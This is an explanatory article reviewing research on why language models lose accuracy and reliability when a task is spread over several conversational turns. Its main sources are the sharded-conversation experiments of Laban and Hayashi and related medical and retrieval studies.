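# Single-turn strength and multi-turn consistency in language models that give long, confident answers

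## Single-turn and multi-turn tests of chat models

A chat model is a language model that replies to messages from a user. Each turn of a conversation consists of a user message and the model's reply. Researchers mostly test these models on a single turn, putting the whole task in one message and scoring only the first reply. Many people instead start with part of a request and supply the rest over later turns.

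Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, reproduce an example in which a simulated user wants a total calorie count and gives the details in six pieces. Without waiting for the details, the model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, describes four unrelated pastries in its first reply. It reads the real details correctly when they arrive, but keeps updating its invented pastries alongside them. These still interfere with its last reply, which gives the calories for the mini blueberry muffins only, half of the calculation. The right total was 85,000.

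### What the model reads at each turn

A guess can persist across turns because the model processes its own earlier replies again each time it responds. The model retains nothing between turns, so before each reply, software joins the whole conversation into one text and gives it to the model as input.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training chat models, shows the chat format. Markers in the text label each message as "system" (the developer's standing instructions), "user" (the person) or "assistant" (the model). The text ends with a marker that opens the assistant's next message, and the model continues from there one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In Lambert's example, the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, the assistant replies "Oh just 6", and the user asks whether it is sure. When the model answers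 the second question, its input includes its own earlier reply, which only the label distinguishes from what the user wrote.

These earlier replies make up the assistant history. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether this history is only a record of the conversation or also changes how well the model does later. A case from real chats in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it can. A user had asked for code using UMAP, a method for drawing complicated data as a flat map, and three turns later asked for a different method, t-SNE. With its earlier reply in the history, the model carried a setting over from the UMAP code into the t-SNE code, where it caused a bug. The new code was correct when that reply was removed. The usual practice is to keep the whole history, though some coding tools, such as Claude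 Code and Cursor, summarise or discard older material when a conversation grows long.

### How developers train a chat model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field for policymakers, describes pretraining, the first stage of training, as weeks or months of exposure to billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. The model learns to predict what comes next. The resulting base model contains a great deal of information but converses poorly. Lambert gives one the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar.

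Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the same prediction task using example replies, so that it learns to answer a request instead of continuing it. The model is trained to predict only the replies, with the user's words as context. When an example has several turns, developers can train on every assistant reply or only the last.

Preference training works on whole replies. People, or a model imitating them, look at two replies to the same message and pick the better one. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any reply a score r. The standard formula turns two scores into a probability that a judge prefers reply A to reply B:

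P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The predicted chance that a judge prefers one reply to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The chat model then produces many replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes less computation, leaves out the reward model and trains the chat model directly on the judged pairs. Lambert describes this stage as largely a matter of style. It can also teach things nobody intended, if the judges' choices favour them.

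The newest stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), rewards answers for being correct rather than for being preferred. The model attempts each problem in a set several times, a program marks the answers, and training shifts the model towards the correct attempts. The process then repeats on the same problems. RLVR suits mathematics and code, where a program can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

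*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes these training stages in the order given here. Many models depart from this order. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, notes that developers of reasoning models and agents often skip preference training altogether. A fault in a model cannot be blamed on a stage that the model never went through.

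Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) observe in *TURNWISE* that open training recipes consist mainly of single-turn data, and that developers who add longer conversations do so without studying what those conversations contribute. The large companies disclose much less about their methods, so it is plausible but not confirmed that their models are also trained mostly on single replies.

### What a single-turn benchmark grades

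GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems, is a typical single-turn test. One problem asks how long a boy needs to reach 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours. The grader finds the number in the reply, strips the formatting and compares it with the reference answer. Programming tests are also graded automatically. HumanEval runs the model's function on a set of inputs, and Spider runs the model's database query and checks the result. Open-ended requests have no reference answer, so AlpacaEval uses a language model to choose between two replies to the same request.

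On a test like GSM8K, the message contains everything the model needs, so the best response is always an immediate, full answer, and a clarifying question gets no credit. The score therefore doesn't show whether a model would ask for a missing number or make one up.

### What "consistent" and "conservative" can mean

Calling a model consistent over a conversation can mean any of three things. One is that its answers don't get worse when a task is spread over several turns. For example, a model that solves the snowball problem in a single message also solves it when Jay's numbers are given one message at a time.

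Consistency can also mean that repeated runs give similar results. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same conversation can go well in one run and badly in the next. Laban and Hayashi measure this by running each instruction several times. A model's aptitude is its score at the 90th percentile of those runs, roughly its best case, and its unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. They use an invented example to show that an average score hides this difference. Two models can both average 60% on ten instructions with ten runs each, yet be very different to work with. One may solve six instructions every time and the other four never, which gives it an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of zero. The other may solve nine instructions in six or seven runs out of ten and always fail the last, which gives it an aptitude of 90 and an unreliability of 90.

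The remaining property is that the model does not change its position without good reason. For example, if it says five hours and the user asks whether it is sure, it still says five hours. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) uses "consistency" in this sense, for answers that stay the same when challenged repeatedly.

A model can answer consistently across turns and still be wrong. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about videos, counts how often a model repeats an answer that the newest clue has just ruled out. A model that always did this would never waver under pressure, and its results might be identical on every run, but it would be useless. A count of changed answers is therefore not very informative on its own, so *Not One Belief* (2026) separates right-to-wrong changes from wrong-to-right changes.

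"Conservative" has a similar problem, since it can describe a model that is slow to change an answer or one that is slow to give an answer at all. The model that keeps saying five hours is conservative in the first sense. The second sense can apply when a user asks how far a dog is from the house but doesn't say how long it ran. Laban and Hayashi sort replies to such requests into seven types. A model can attempt an answer ("50 meters"), ask one clarifying question, ask several, discuss the problem without answering, hedge by giving one distance if the dog started at the house and another if it started at the park, refuse, or return nothing. All of these except the answer attempt and the empty reply are conservative in the second sense.

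Being slow to commit to an answer and being slow to change it need not go together. A model that states a distance immediately and then defends it against every objection is quick to commit but slow to change. The reverse is true of a model that asks three questions first and then revises its answer freely. A model that declines to answer, and keeps declining whatever the user suggests, has both habits.

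### Three kinds of multi-turn test

Multi-turn tests differ in what the later messages do, and so in which of these properties they can detect.

In a test of gradual revelation, the user's later messages supply details missing from the first. The first message might ask only how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages then give, one at a time, how fast he makes snowballs, how many he needs and how fast they melt. Laban and Hayashi call this a sharded conversation. No single message contains enough to solve the problem, so an early answer has to rest on a guess. A major advantage is that the same problem, with the same grader, also exists in single-turn form, so the two scores are directly comparable. A limitation is that the simulated user always supplies every detail eventually, which real users don't always do.

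Other tests use follow-up requests that a model can answer without seeing the earlier ones. Graf and colleagues build conversations of up to eight user messages on related topics, ending with a request from AlpacaEval. A judge compares the model's final reply with a reply to the same request asked by itself. In one version, GPT-4 writes the second reply, which serves as a fixed, strong baseline. In the other, the model under test writes it, so a win rate below 50% means that the model does worse with the earlier conversation than without it. GPT-4 also writes the earlier assistant replies in these conversations. This keeps the comparison between models fair, but the test therefore does not show how a model's own earlier mistakes affect its later replies.

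Laban and Hayashi call such tasks episodic and object that they make the models look better than they are, because they don't require combining information from several turns. The objection is sound, but Huang and colleagues found many self-contained requests in the middle of real conversations, so a test built from such requests measures something users do encounter.

The third kind of test challenges an answer the model has given. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) has a plain version with two turns, in which the model answers a question and then replies to a challenge. The challenges come from templates, in three strengths and six types. Some dispute a fact or demand a source, and others question the model's competence. All of them avoid insults, so that a change of answer is a response to the challenge and not to abuse.

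*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies gentler pressure by introducing the options of multiple-choice medical questions over several turns. The model first chooses between the right answer and a wrong one. Each later turn suggests another wrong option, and the model can stick or switch. Its score after any number of turns is the share of questions on which it has held the right answer at every turn so far. In a second version, the right answer is missing from the list, and the model should choose "none of the above" and keep that answer. In a third, the model declines a wrong option, then sees the right one and should switch to it.

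In that last pair, a model that refuses to change its answer gets full marks in one version and none in the other, so whoever scores a challenge test needs to know which answers are right.

### The claim and its parts

If developers train and select models for single replies, they may be favoring long, confident, immediate answers, and those answers could be what hurts performance when a task unfolds over several turns. The strongest version of this claim is that the models with the best single-turn scores lose the most performance over multiple turns. It combines several claims that could be true or false separately.

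Whether and how much performance falls from single-turn to multi-turn tests may depend on the task and the kind of test. Whether the strongest models fall furthest can also depend on how the drop is measured. Suppose one model drops from 90 to 60 and another from 45 to 30. The stronger model loses 30 points and the weaker one 15, but each loses a third of its single-turn score. Comparing points lost can mislead because a model that starts at 20 cannot lose 30 points, however badly it does over multiple turns.

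The claim attributes failure to answering before the task is fully specified, writing at length, and being slow to change an answer or commit to one. Each habit may accompany failure without causing it. For example, a hard problem could lead to both a long reply and a wrong one. The strongest evidence comes from experiments that change only the habit or the assistant's earlier replies.

Whether training causes the multi-turn losses is a separate question. Preference training and RLVR reward different things, and a model might pick up the same habit from either, or from earlier training on example replies. Even if single-turn training did cause the losses, single-turn strength need not require them. That depends on whether developers can retrain a model to do better over several turns without making its first replies worse.

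## How much performance falls when a task is spread over several turns

Laban and Hayashi took problems from well-known single-turn tests and gave them to 15 models, both whole and in pieces over several turns. According to Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* (2026), the page for the experiment's code, they released the results in May 2025 and the work won a best paper award at ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference. On average, the models lost 39% of their single-turn score when the problems came in pieces. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how the researchers built and scored the conversations.

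### Cutting an instruction into shards

GPT-4o splits the snowball problem into separate facts and rewrites each one as something a person might type by itself. The first shard is the question, and four more give the reason for the snowballs, Jay's speed, his target and the melting.

Suppose the shards arrive in that order. Once the target has been given, the model can divide 60 by 20 and answer three hours, which is correct given the shards so far. The shard about melting then changes the answer to five hours. The model has to discard its old answer, because nothing it could add to "three hours" would make it right.

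Rewriting a problem as shards can lose information, so Laban and Hayashi ran each problem ten times as originally written, ten times with all the shards listed in one message, and ten times with that list shuffled. They kept the problem only if scores on both lists were at least 80% of the score on the original. They also dropped any instruction that contained fewer than three separate facts. Two of the researchers reviewed every remaining instruction by hand and merged or reworded shards that nobody would naturally type.

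### Simulating the user and scoring the replies

A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, simulates the user. It receives all the shards and the conversation so far, and at each turn it picks the shard that fits best and rewords it lightly. For example, if the tested model responds with a question about how fast Jay works, the simulated user replies with his speed. Each user message reveals at most one shard.

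The model under test gets only the background it needs, such as the layout of a database, and no warning that the user will supply more details later. Adding such a warning to the developer's instructions raised scores by only about 1%, even though a model that expected more details could wait for them.

GPT-4o-mini also sorts each reply into one of the seven types, from answer attempt to refusal. If the reply is an answer attempt, GPT-4o-mini uses a separate prompt to extract the number or code, and the original benchmark's grader marks it. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or the simulated user has no shards left.

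The score for the conversation is the score of its best attempt. A model therefore gets up to five tries at the snowball problem when it arrives in pieces, but only one when it arrives whole. If the model guessed five hours after the second message, it would get full marks, and the conversation would end before it could change its answer. This rule favors the multi-turn version, so grading only the last reply would presumably have produced a larger drop.

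The simulator uses three GPT-4o-mini components, which could introduce many errors. Laban and Hayashi inspected conversations by hand and found that the simulated user revealed exactly one shard about 96% of the time and the classifier was right about 95% of the time. Many of the errors were harmless because the simulated user corrected itself or a later attempt was extracted correctly. About 98% of the conversations were valid, so simulator faults could explain a drop of only a couple of points at most.

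### What CONCAT controls for

The experiment has three main conditions. In FULL, the model gets the original message. In SHARDED, it gets one shard per turn. In CONCAT, it gets all the shards as a bulleted list in one message.

CONCAT tests whether scores fell in SHARDED because the rewriting had made the problems confusing or incomplete. The wording is nearly the same in both, so scores would then fall in CONCAT too, but they barely fell, averaging 95.1% of FULL scores. The researchers had already removed problems on which GPT-4o did badly when they were presented as a list, which helps that figure, but most of the other 14 models also handled the lists well.

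The weakest models, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 13B and Claude 3 Haiku, were an exception. They kept only 86% to 92% of their FULL scores in CONCAT, so part of their SHARDED drop probably comes from the wording.

CONCAT can't show which feature of a conversation lowers performance. In SHARDED, the information arrives late and the model reads its own earlier replies. Separating these two effects requires experiments that alter the model's earlier replies.

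### Average, aptitude and unreliability

The researchers ran each instruction ten times in each condition and scored every run from 0 to 100. From the ten scores they calculated the average P, the aptitude A (the 90th percentile) and the unreliability U (A minus the 10th percentile), and averaged each over the instructions. The full version of their ten-instruction example starts with a model that scores 90% in FULL and gives three ways its score could fall to 60% in SHARDED.

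| Condition | What the model does in ten runs of each instruction | P | A | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FULL | Solves nine every time and one never | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| SHARDED, aptitude falls | Solves six every time and four never | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| SHARDED, reliability falls | Solves three in six runs, six in seven runs and one never | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| SHARDED, both fall | Solves three every time, five in six runs and two never | 60 | 80 | 50 |

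The paper reports an unreliability of 60 for the last case, but its own formula gives 50. The formula averages the gap between good and bad runs, which is 100 points for five instructions and zero for the other five.

Under these definitions, a model can become less reliable without losing aptitude. If it used to solve an instruction in all ten runs and now solves it in three, its 90th percentile is still 100, but its unreliability has risen from 0 to 100. A small loss of aptitude therefore means that the model can still get the answer sometimes, not that it usually does.

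### Results

The 15 models came from eight developers and ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o3. The experiment covered six tasks, with 90 to 120 instructions per task and ten runs of each, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations, and cost about $5,000. Code, Database, Actions (writing commands for other software) and Math are pass/fail tasks. In the other two, the model has to write a new draft at every turn. For Data-to-text, it writes a caption for a table, and a program scores the caption by its word overlap with a reference caption. For Summary, it summarizes about twenty documents with citations, and a language model grades the result.

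Averaging Laban and Hayashi's published scores over the models gives the following.

| Task | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | Relative drop, FULL to SHARDED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 72.1 | 65.6 | 50.6 | 30% |
| Database | 87.6 | 80.9 | 35.6 | 59% |
| Actions | 90.0 | 89.5 | 50.8 | 44% |
| Math | 87.1 | 86.2 | 60.4 | 31% |
| Data-to-text | 35.5 | 35.9 | 24.2 | 32% |
| Summary (13 models) | 21.9 | 21.0 | 14.0 | 36% |

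Scores fell in 87 of the 88 combinations of model and task. The exception was Cohere's Command A, which gained 0.2 points on captions. Scores fell about twice as much on database queries as on code or arithmetic, so a different choice of tasks would have given a different overall figure.

The 39% is a relative drop. For each model, the researchers divide its SHARDED score by its FULL score on each task and average the results. GPT-4.1 kept 75% of its FULL score on Code, 49% on Database, 66% on Actions, 52% on Data-to-text, 77% on Math and 50% on Summary. That averages to 62%, a drop of 38%. Across all 15 models, the average is 61%, a drop of 39%.

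Two other figures in the paper appear to conflict with the 39% drop. A caption in the Laban and Hayashi preprint gives 35%, but the same caption in the conference version gives 39%, so the 35% is probably left over from an earlier calculation. The introduction describes a fall from 90% to 65%. This is an absolute drop of 25 points, which needn't match the 39%, but the relative drop would be only 28%, and the two levels don't match the results by task. Averaged over the six tasks, FULL is 65.7 and SHARDED is 39.3, a loss of 26 points. The 25 points is therefore about right, but 90% is closer to what good models score on the pass/fail tasks than to an average over all tasks.

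The Decoder, a technology news site, mixed up the two measures when it subtracted 39 points from 90 and reported that accuracy had fallen to 51%.

Most of the loss is in reliability. Between FULL and SHARDED, aptitude (the 90th percentile score) fell by 16% on average, and unreliability (the gap between the 90th and 10th percentile scores) rose by 112%. The 90th percentile score fell from about 76 to 65 and the 10th from about 53 to 15, so the gap grew from about 24 points to 50. On a pass/fail task, a gap of 50 means that roughly half of the instructions succeed in some runs and fail in others.

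In FULL, models with higher aptitude were also more reliable. That link mostly disappeared in SHARDED, where nearly every model had an unreliability between 44 and 56. A user therefore has good reason to trust a single run of GPT-4.1 on a complete request, but much less reason to trust it in a conversation.

### Smaller and larger pieces

The drop might come from splitting instructions into one fact per message, which few people do. To test this, Laban and Hayashi took 31 instructions with eight shards each and regrouped the shards into every number of pieces from one to eight, keeping the content the same. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on each version.

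Even splitting an instruction in two made both models less reliable. GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 points with everything in one message to 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. GPT-4o-mini's rose from 32 to 45 with two pieces and stayed between 53 and 65 with more. The researchers conclude that the number of pieces matters little once there is more than one. This fits GPT-4o-mini fairly well, but GPT-4o kept getting less reliable as the number of pieces grew, so further splitting seems to do some additional harm.

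They also point out that these instructions were unusually complicated, since most in the main experiment have three to five shards. Half of an eight-shard instruction still leaves out a lot. This test can't rule out that performance falls less when a simple request is missing one detail.

### Turning down the randomness

If the problem is unreliability, developers might try to fix it by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. At the default of 1, a model often picks words other than the most likely one, and at 0 it almost always picks the most likely.

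When Laban and Hayashi lowered the model's temperature from 1 to 0, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 in FULL, where the whole task arrives in a single message, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 16.0 to 6.8. In SHARDED, where the task is spread over several turns, GPT-4o's fell only from 41.0 to 31.8 and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 49.8 to 51.0, with the simulated user still at 1. With both the model and the simulated user at 0, each model's unreliability was still about 30.

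The researchers attribute this to small differences that build up over a conversation. Commercial models can give different replies to the same input even at temperature 0, and one different word in an early reply changes the model's input at every later turn. A single-turn test has no later turns for such a difference to affect.

### A task with no drop

Laban and Hayashi also tried a seventh task, translating a ten-sentence document from German into English. In the multi-turn version, each message added two sentences and the model had to translate everything so far. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation.

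Neither model did worse in SHARDED than in FULL. GPT-4o-mini scored 41.7 in FULL, 43.4 in CONCAT and 42.1 in SHARDED, while GPT-4o scored 35.9, 38.5 and 40.9. BLEU is a crude measure and may miss faults that span sentences, such as a name translated in two ways, but it would have detected losses as large as those on the other tasks.

When a new German sentence arrives, the model can keep its earlier translation and add to it, but in the snowball problem the melting changes the answer itself. Spreading a task over several messages is apparently not enough to cause the drop. The researchers suggest that three conditions matter: the model has to produce something new, the request has to contain several requirements, and each new requirement has to affect the whole solution. The translation task supports the last condition, but one task and two models are weak evidence, and the researchers did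 not vary the conditions separately.

### How far the results apply to real conversations

Laban and Hayashi argue that their experiment probably understates how much performance falls over several turns. The simulated user states the goal in the first message, never changes its mind or gives up, and has always supplied every fact by the end. Real users are less reliable in all of these ways.

There are also reasons to suspect the opposite. The simulated user rarely objects to a wrong answer. If a real user knew about the melting and the model said three hours, they would quite likely point out the mistake, which would give the model a direct reason to start again. Real users can also write longer messages or paste in the whole problem. In an experiment the researchers mention, people who had to put complete problems to a chatbot in their own words gave every detail 34% of the time. Incomplete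 requests are therefore common, but this doesn't show how often they lead to failures like those in the simulation. Without a comparable test on real users, the direction of the error is uncertain.

The tasks are also limited to English text and to answers that a program or a language model can grade against a standard. In a more open-ended task, such as writing a short story, someone still working out what they want may not mind a first draft based on guesses, and may even find the guesses useful.

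### Newer models

The strongest models in the original experiment date from early 2025, and developers have replaced them several times since. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported on a follow-up in which Laban's team ran the same six tasks on GPT-5 and newer models. The average drop shrank from 39% to 33%. Models improved most on the Python task, where some lost only 10% to 20%.

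Even this modest improvement may be overstated. The Decoder describes the new drop as the difference between SHARDED and CONCAT, while the original 39% compares SHARDED with FULL. Measured against CONCAT, the original drop would have been about 36%. If the baselines differ, newer models have reduced the drop by about three percentage points rather than six.

More recently, in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 published claims about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and called a claim expired if a fifth or less of the original effect was left. By that standard, 44% of the claims had expired. Another 34%, including difficulty with multi-turn instructions, had weakened but not disappeared. Multi-turn difficulty is a broader category than the sharded test, so this result doesn't update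 the 39% figure, but it suggests that progress since early 2025 has reduced the problem without removing it.

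## Whether the strongest single-turn models lose the most

In the sharded experiment, the best models lost the most points, but they also started with the highest scores. Averaged over Laban and Hayashi's six tasks, the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost 31 points, falling from 78 in FULL to 47 in SHARDED. The weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, lost 19, falling from 43 to 25. By the paper's measure, though, the two kept almost the same share of their single-turn scores, 64.5% for Gemini and 62.5% for Llama.

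### Points lost and share kept

The two averages hide large differences between tasks.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, FULL to SHARDED | Share kept | Gemini 2.5 Pro, FULL to SHARDED | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 27.4 to 21.7 | 79% | 97.4 to 68.1 | 70% |
| Database | 64.1 to 25.9 | 40% | 97.3 to 43.8 | 45% |
| Actions | 82.9 to 45.5 | 55% | 97.8 to 36.3 | 37% |
| Data-to-text | 13.7 to 13.3 | 97% | 54.8 to 46.2 | 84% |
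| Math | 63.9 to 37.4 | 59% | 90.2 to 64.3 | 71% |
| Summary | 7.6 to 3.4 | 45% | 31.2 to 24.9 | 80% |

Gemini and Llama each kept the larger share of their score on three tasks. The Actions task best fits the claim that the strongest single-turn models lose the most, since Gemini started 15 points ahead of Llama and finished 9 behind. On Summary, Gemini kept most of its score, while Llama lost more than half.

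Across the 13 of 15 models that did all six tasks, the correlation between a model's average FULL score and the points it lost is about 0.9. It drops to about 0.6 without the two weakest models. The correlation between FULL score and the share of it kept is about 0.35, so if anything the stronger models kept a slightly larger share, but with 13 models this could easily be chance. OLMo 2 13B and Claude 3 Haiku kept the least, just over half, and both were among the three weakest models.

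Laban and Hayashi attribute part of the pattern in point losses to a floor effect, meaning that a model with a low single-turn score has less room to fall. Dividing by the single-turn score corrects for this only if the lowest realistic score is zero, and often it isn't. Guessing on a four-option test, for example, gets about 25%. On the caption task, almost any sentence about the right table shares some words with the reference caption, so Llama's single-turn score of 13.7 may already have been close to the minimum. If so, Llama kept 97% of that score only because it had little room to fall. With the caption task excluded, Llama keeps an average of 56% of its single-turn score and Gemini keeps 61%.

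Regression to the mean can also make the best models look fragile. Suppose two equally good models would average 75 on a first question and 60 on a later one, but by luck one scores 78 on the first question and the other 72. If both then score 60, the lucky model seems to have lost 18 points and the unlucky one 12. Laban and Hayashi's averages come from enough runs to contain little luck of this kind. More runs don't help, however, if a model has seen a benchmark's questions in training. Its FULL score then overstates its ability, which makes its loss in SHARDED too large.

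The FULL and SHARDED versions at least contain the same problem. Many other studies compare a model's first reply in a conversation with its later ones, even though the later questions may be harder.

### Patients' follow-up questions

The most direct support for the claim comes from medicine. In *THREADMED-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) collected conversations from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified medical professionals answer patients. They tested five models on 238 conversations, each with at least three questions from the same patient. Each model answered the questions in order, with its earlier replies in the conversation history. GPT-4o then compared each reply with the physician's and scored it 100 if correct, 50 if partly correct or 0 if wrong.

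| Model | First question | Third question | Relative drop | Third question, with physicians' replies as history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 59.0 | 22% | 50.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 47.3 | 35% | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 50.2 | 14% | 45.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 42.6 | 17% | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.1 | 15% | 35.7 |

The two models with the best first answers lost the most by either measure. GPT-5 lost 16.2 points and Claude Haiku lost 25.0, compared with 8.0 for GPT-4o. The paper's discussion gives relative losses of 11% for GPT-5 and 27.5% for Claude Haiku, but its scores give 22% and 35%. The margins of error are about four points either way, so luck alone is unlikely to explain Claude Haiku's loss.

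Munnangi and Savage think that training a model to give thorough, confident single replies makes it worse at following a patient's story as it develops, and that GPT-4o held up better because its style is briefer and more conservative. Their word counts don't fit this explanation well, since GPT-4o averaged 264 words per reply and Claude Haiku, which fell furthest, averaged only 227. They also did not train any models, so the link to training is a guess.

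Munnangi and Savage conclude that the later questions are mostly just harder. To test whether the models' own earlier replies were lowering their scores, they replaced those replies with the physicians' and asked the later questions again. If the models' replies were the cause, scores should have risen. Claude Haiku gained 3.6 points, but GPT-5 scored 9 points lower than with its own replies, and GPT-4o and Llama also did worse.

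That could also explain why the strongest models lost the most. The five models' scores span 28 points on the first question but only about 15 on the third, with physicians' replies as the conversation history. If a question is so hard that every model does badly on it, the model that had been scoring highest will lose the most points, whether or not it is particularly weak in conversations.

This experiment also has a mismatch: the patients wrote their follow-ups in response to a physician, so in the main test a model may have to answer a question about advice it never gave. Using the physicians' replies removes that mismatch, but they average 62 words, and a model that reads them as its own may start writing equally short replies, which the grader marks down for any missing recommendation or warning. The experiment can't separate these effects, so question difficulty is the most likely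 main cause, but this hasn't been established.

Munnangi and Savage also measure a model's consistency within a conversation by the gap between its best and worst replies. Of the five models, Llama was the most consistent and Claude Haiku the least. Llama's gap was small largely because it was fully correct on only 6% of questions, which left little room for a larger one. They also found that one wrong reply often follows another. GPT-5 was wrong 39% of the time after a wrong reply and 6% of the time after a correct one. They interpret this as one error leading to the next, but a conversation about an obscure illness would produce the same run of errors even if no error caused another.

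### Questions that require a document search

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (Handa and Azad, 2026) adapts the sharded test to systems that search a collection of documents before answering. It turns 750 questions into conversations and combines ten language models with seven search methods. Each question, such as who wrote the novel behind a Stanley Kubrick film that a certain album samples, requires several facts to answer. The score, F1, measures word overlap between the answer and the reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100.

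The best search method in FULL, HippoRAG2, lost the most points when the question arrived in pieces, falling from 50.6 to 43.8. Handa and Azad conclude that single-turn quality doesn't predict how well a method maintains its performance in conversation. However, BM25, a keyword search and one of the two weakest methods, lost the largest share of its FULL score, 18% compared with 13% for HippoRAG2.

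Splitting the question across turns also seems to have done HippoRAG2 little harm. It had already lost 7.1 points in CONCAT, where all the pieces arrive in one message, and it regained 0.3 in SHARDED. HippoRAG2 searches with the user's wording, so it finds different documents when the same question is reworded as a list of conversational clues. Three methods that first have a language model pick out the names or keywords lost only 1.4 to 2.8 points from the rewording. The loss that looked like support for the claim therefore comes mostly from rewording, and HippoRAG2 is a search method, not a chat model.

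Among the ten chat models, the five with the best FULL scores lost less in SHARDED than the other five, contrary to the claim. Averaged over the search methods, the stronger five lost between 2% and 11% of their FULL scores, and the other five lost between 14% and 24%. The stronger five also lost fewer points, 3.9 on average compared with 6.3. GPT-5.6 Luna, the best model in FULL, lost 5.4 points and was still the best in SHARDED.

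Handa and Azad point out an exception among the better models. Llama 3.3 70B led Gemma 4 31B by five points in FULL but by 0.4 in SHARDED, where they scored 44.0 and 43.6. Gemma lost only 0.7 points on average, although its unreliability nearly doubled, from 7.6 to 15.0. Its best runs improved and its worst runs got worse, and the two changes mostly cancelled out in the average.

Smaller models might have received worse documents, so Handa and Azad compared pairs of FULL and SHARDED conversations in which the search had found every passage needed. All ten models still did worse in SHARDED, by between 4 points for Gemma and 19 for Qwen3 14B. The four smallest models lost 17 to 19 points each. Only a quarter of the pairs met this condition, and most of them involved questions that need fewer passages. On those questions at least, the smaller models were worse at combining facts from different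 turns.

### The same request with and without a conversation

Graf and colleagues avoid the problem of harder later questions by using the same final request in the single-turn and multi-turn versions. Absolute compares the model's multi-turn reply with a fixed baseline reply from GPT-4, and AlpacaEval is its single-turn equivalent. Self compares the multi-turn reply with the model's own single-turn reply, so a score below 50 means that the conversation made the reply worse.

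| Model | AlpacaEval (request alone) | Absolute (after a conversation) | Self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 42.2 | 36.8 | 38.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 60.1 | 52.4 | 34.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 49.7 | 48.9 | 53.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 69.6 | 67.7 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3 | 18.7 | 40.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.7 | 26.3 | 36.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.4 | 82.5 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 68.0 | 68.2 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 88.5 | 83.5 | 40.2 |
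| GPT-5.2 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 47.6 |

In each of the three open families (Olmo, Qwen and Llama), the larger model has the better single-turn score and the lower Self score. This is the cleanest evidence for the claim, because the final request is the same and the two models in a family have similar training. The differences are four to five points, and each model was run once.

The pattern doesn't extend across families. Qwen 3 32B has more than four times Llama 3.1 8B's single-turn score and a much better Self score. GPT-5 Chat and GPT-5.2 are both among the best models on single requests, but GPT-5 Chat's performance dropped much more in the conversation. Across all ten models, AlpacaEval and Self scores have a weak positive correlation, so a model's family seems to matter more than its strength.

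The design may also put stronger models at a small disadvantage. GPT-4 supplied the earlier replies, which are better than Llama 3.1 8B's own and might serve as good examples for it. They are probably worse than GPT-5 Chat's own replies and might worsen its style. Graf and colleagues tested for this by using weaker replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The Self scores mostly fell by one or two points, and the ranking didn't change. But they tested only versions of Olmo 3 7B, so the results can't show how much weaker replies would lower a frontier model's scores.

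### Tests in which weaker models lose more

In *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Myung (2026) tested nine models on three everyday tasks and concluded that smaller models are especially vulnerable. The first task is to keep following an instruction from the start of the conversation, such as answering in at most five sentences, when the last message asks for the whole history of the Byzantine Empire. The second is to choose the right tool (weather, stocks, recipes and so on) after the user has jumped between topics. The third is to work out the final date, time and party size of a restaurant booking after the user has changed their mind or mentioned someone else's booking.

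The instruction task supports this conclusion. GPT-4o fell from 96% to 63% and GPT-4o-mini from 93% to 24%, although their single-turn scores were nearly equal. Qwen3 32B fell from 92% to 54%, and Qwen3 8B from 83% to 27%. Ministral 8B lost the second-fewest points, after Gemini 2.5 Flash, but this is a floor effect, since it started at only 27% and lost well over half of that, ending at 11%.

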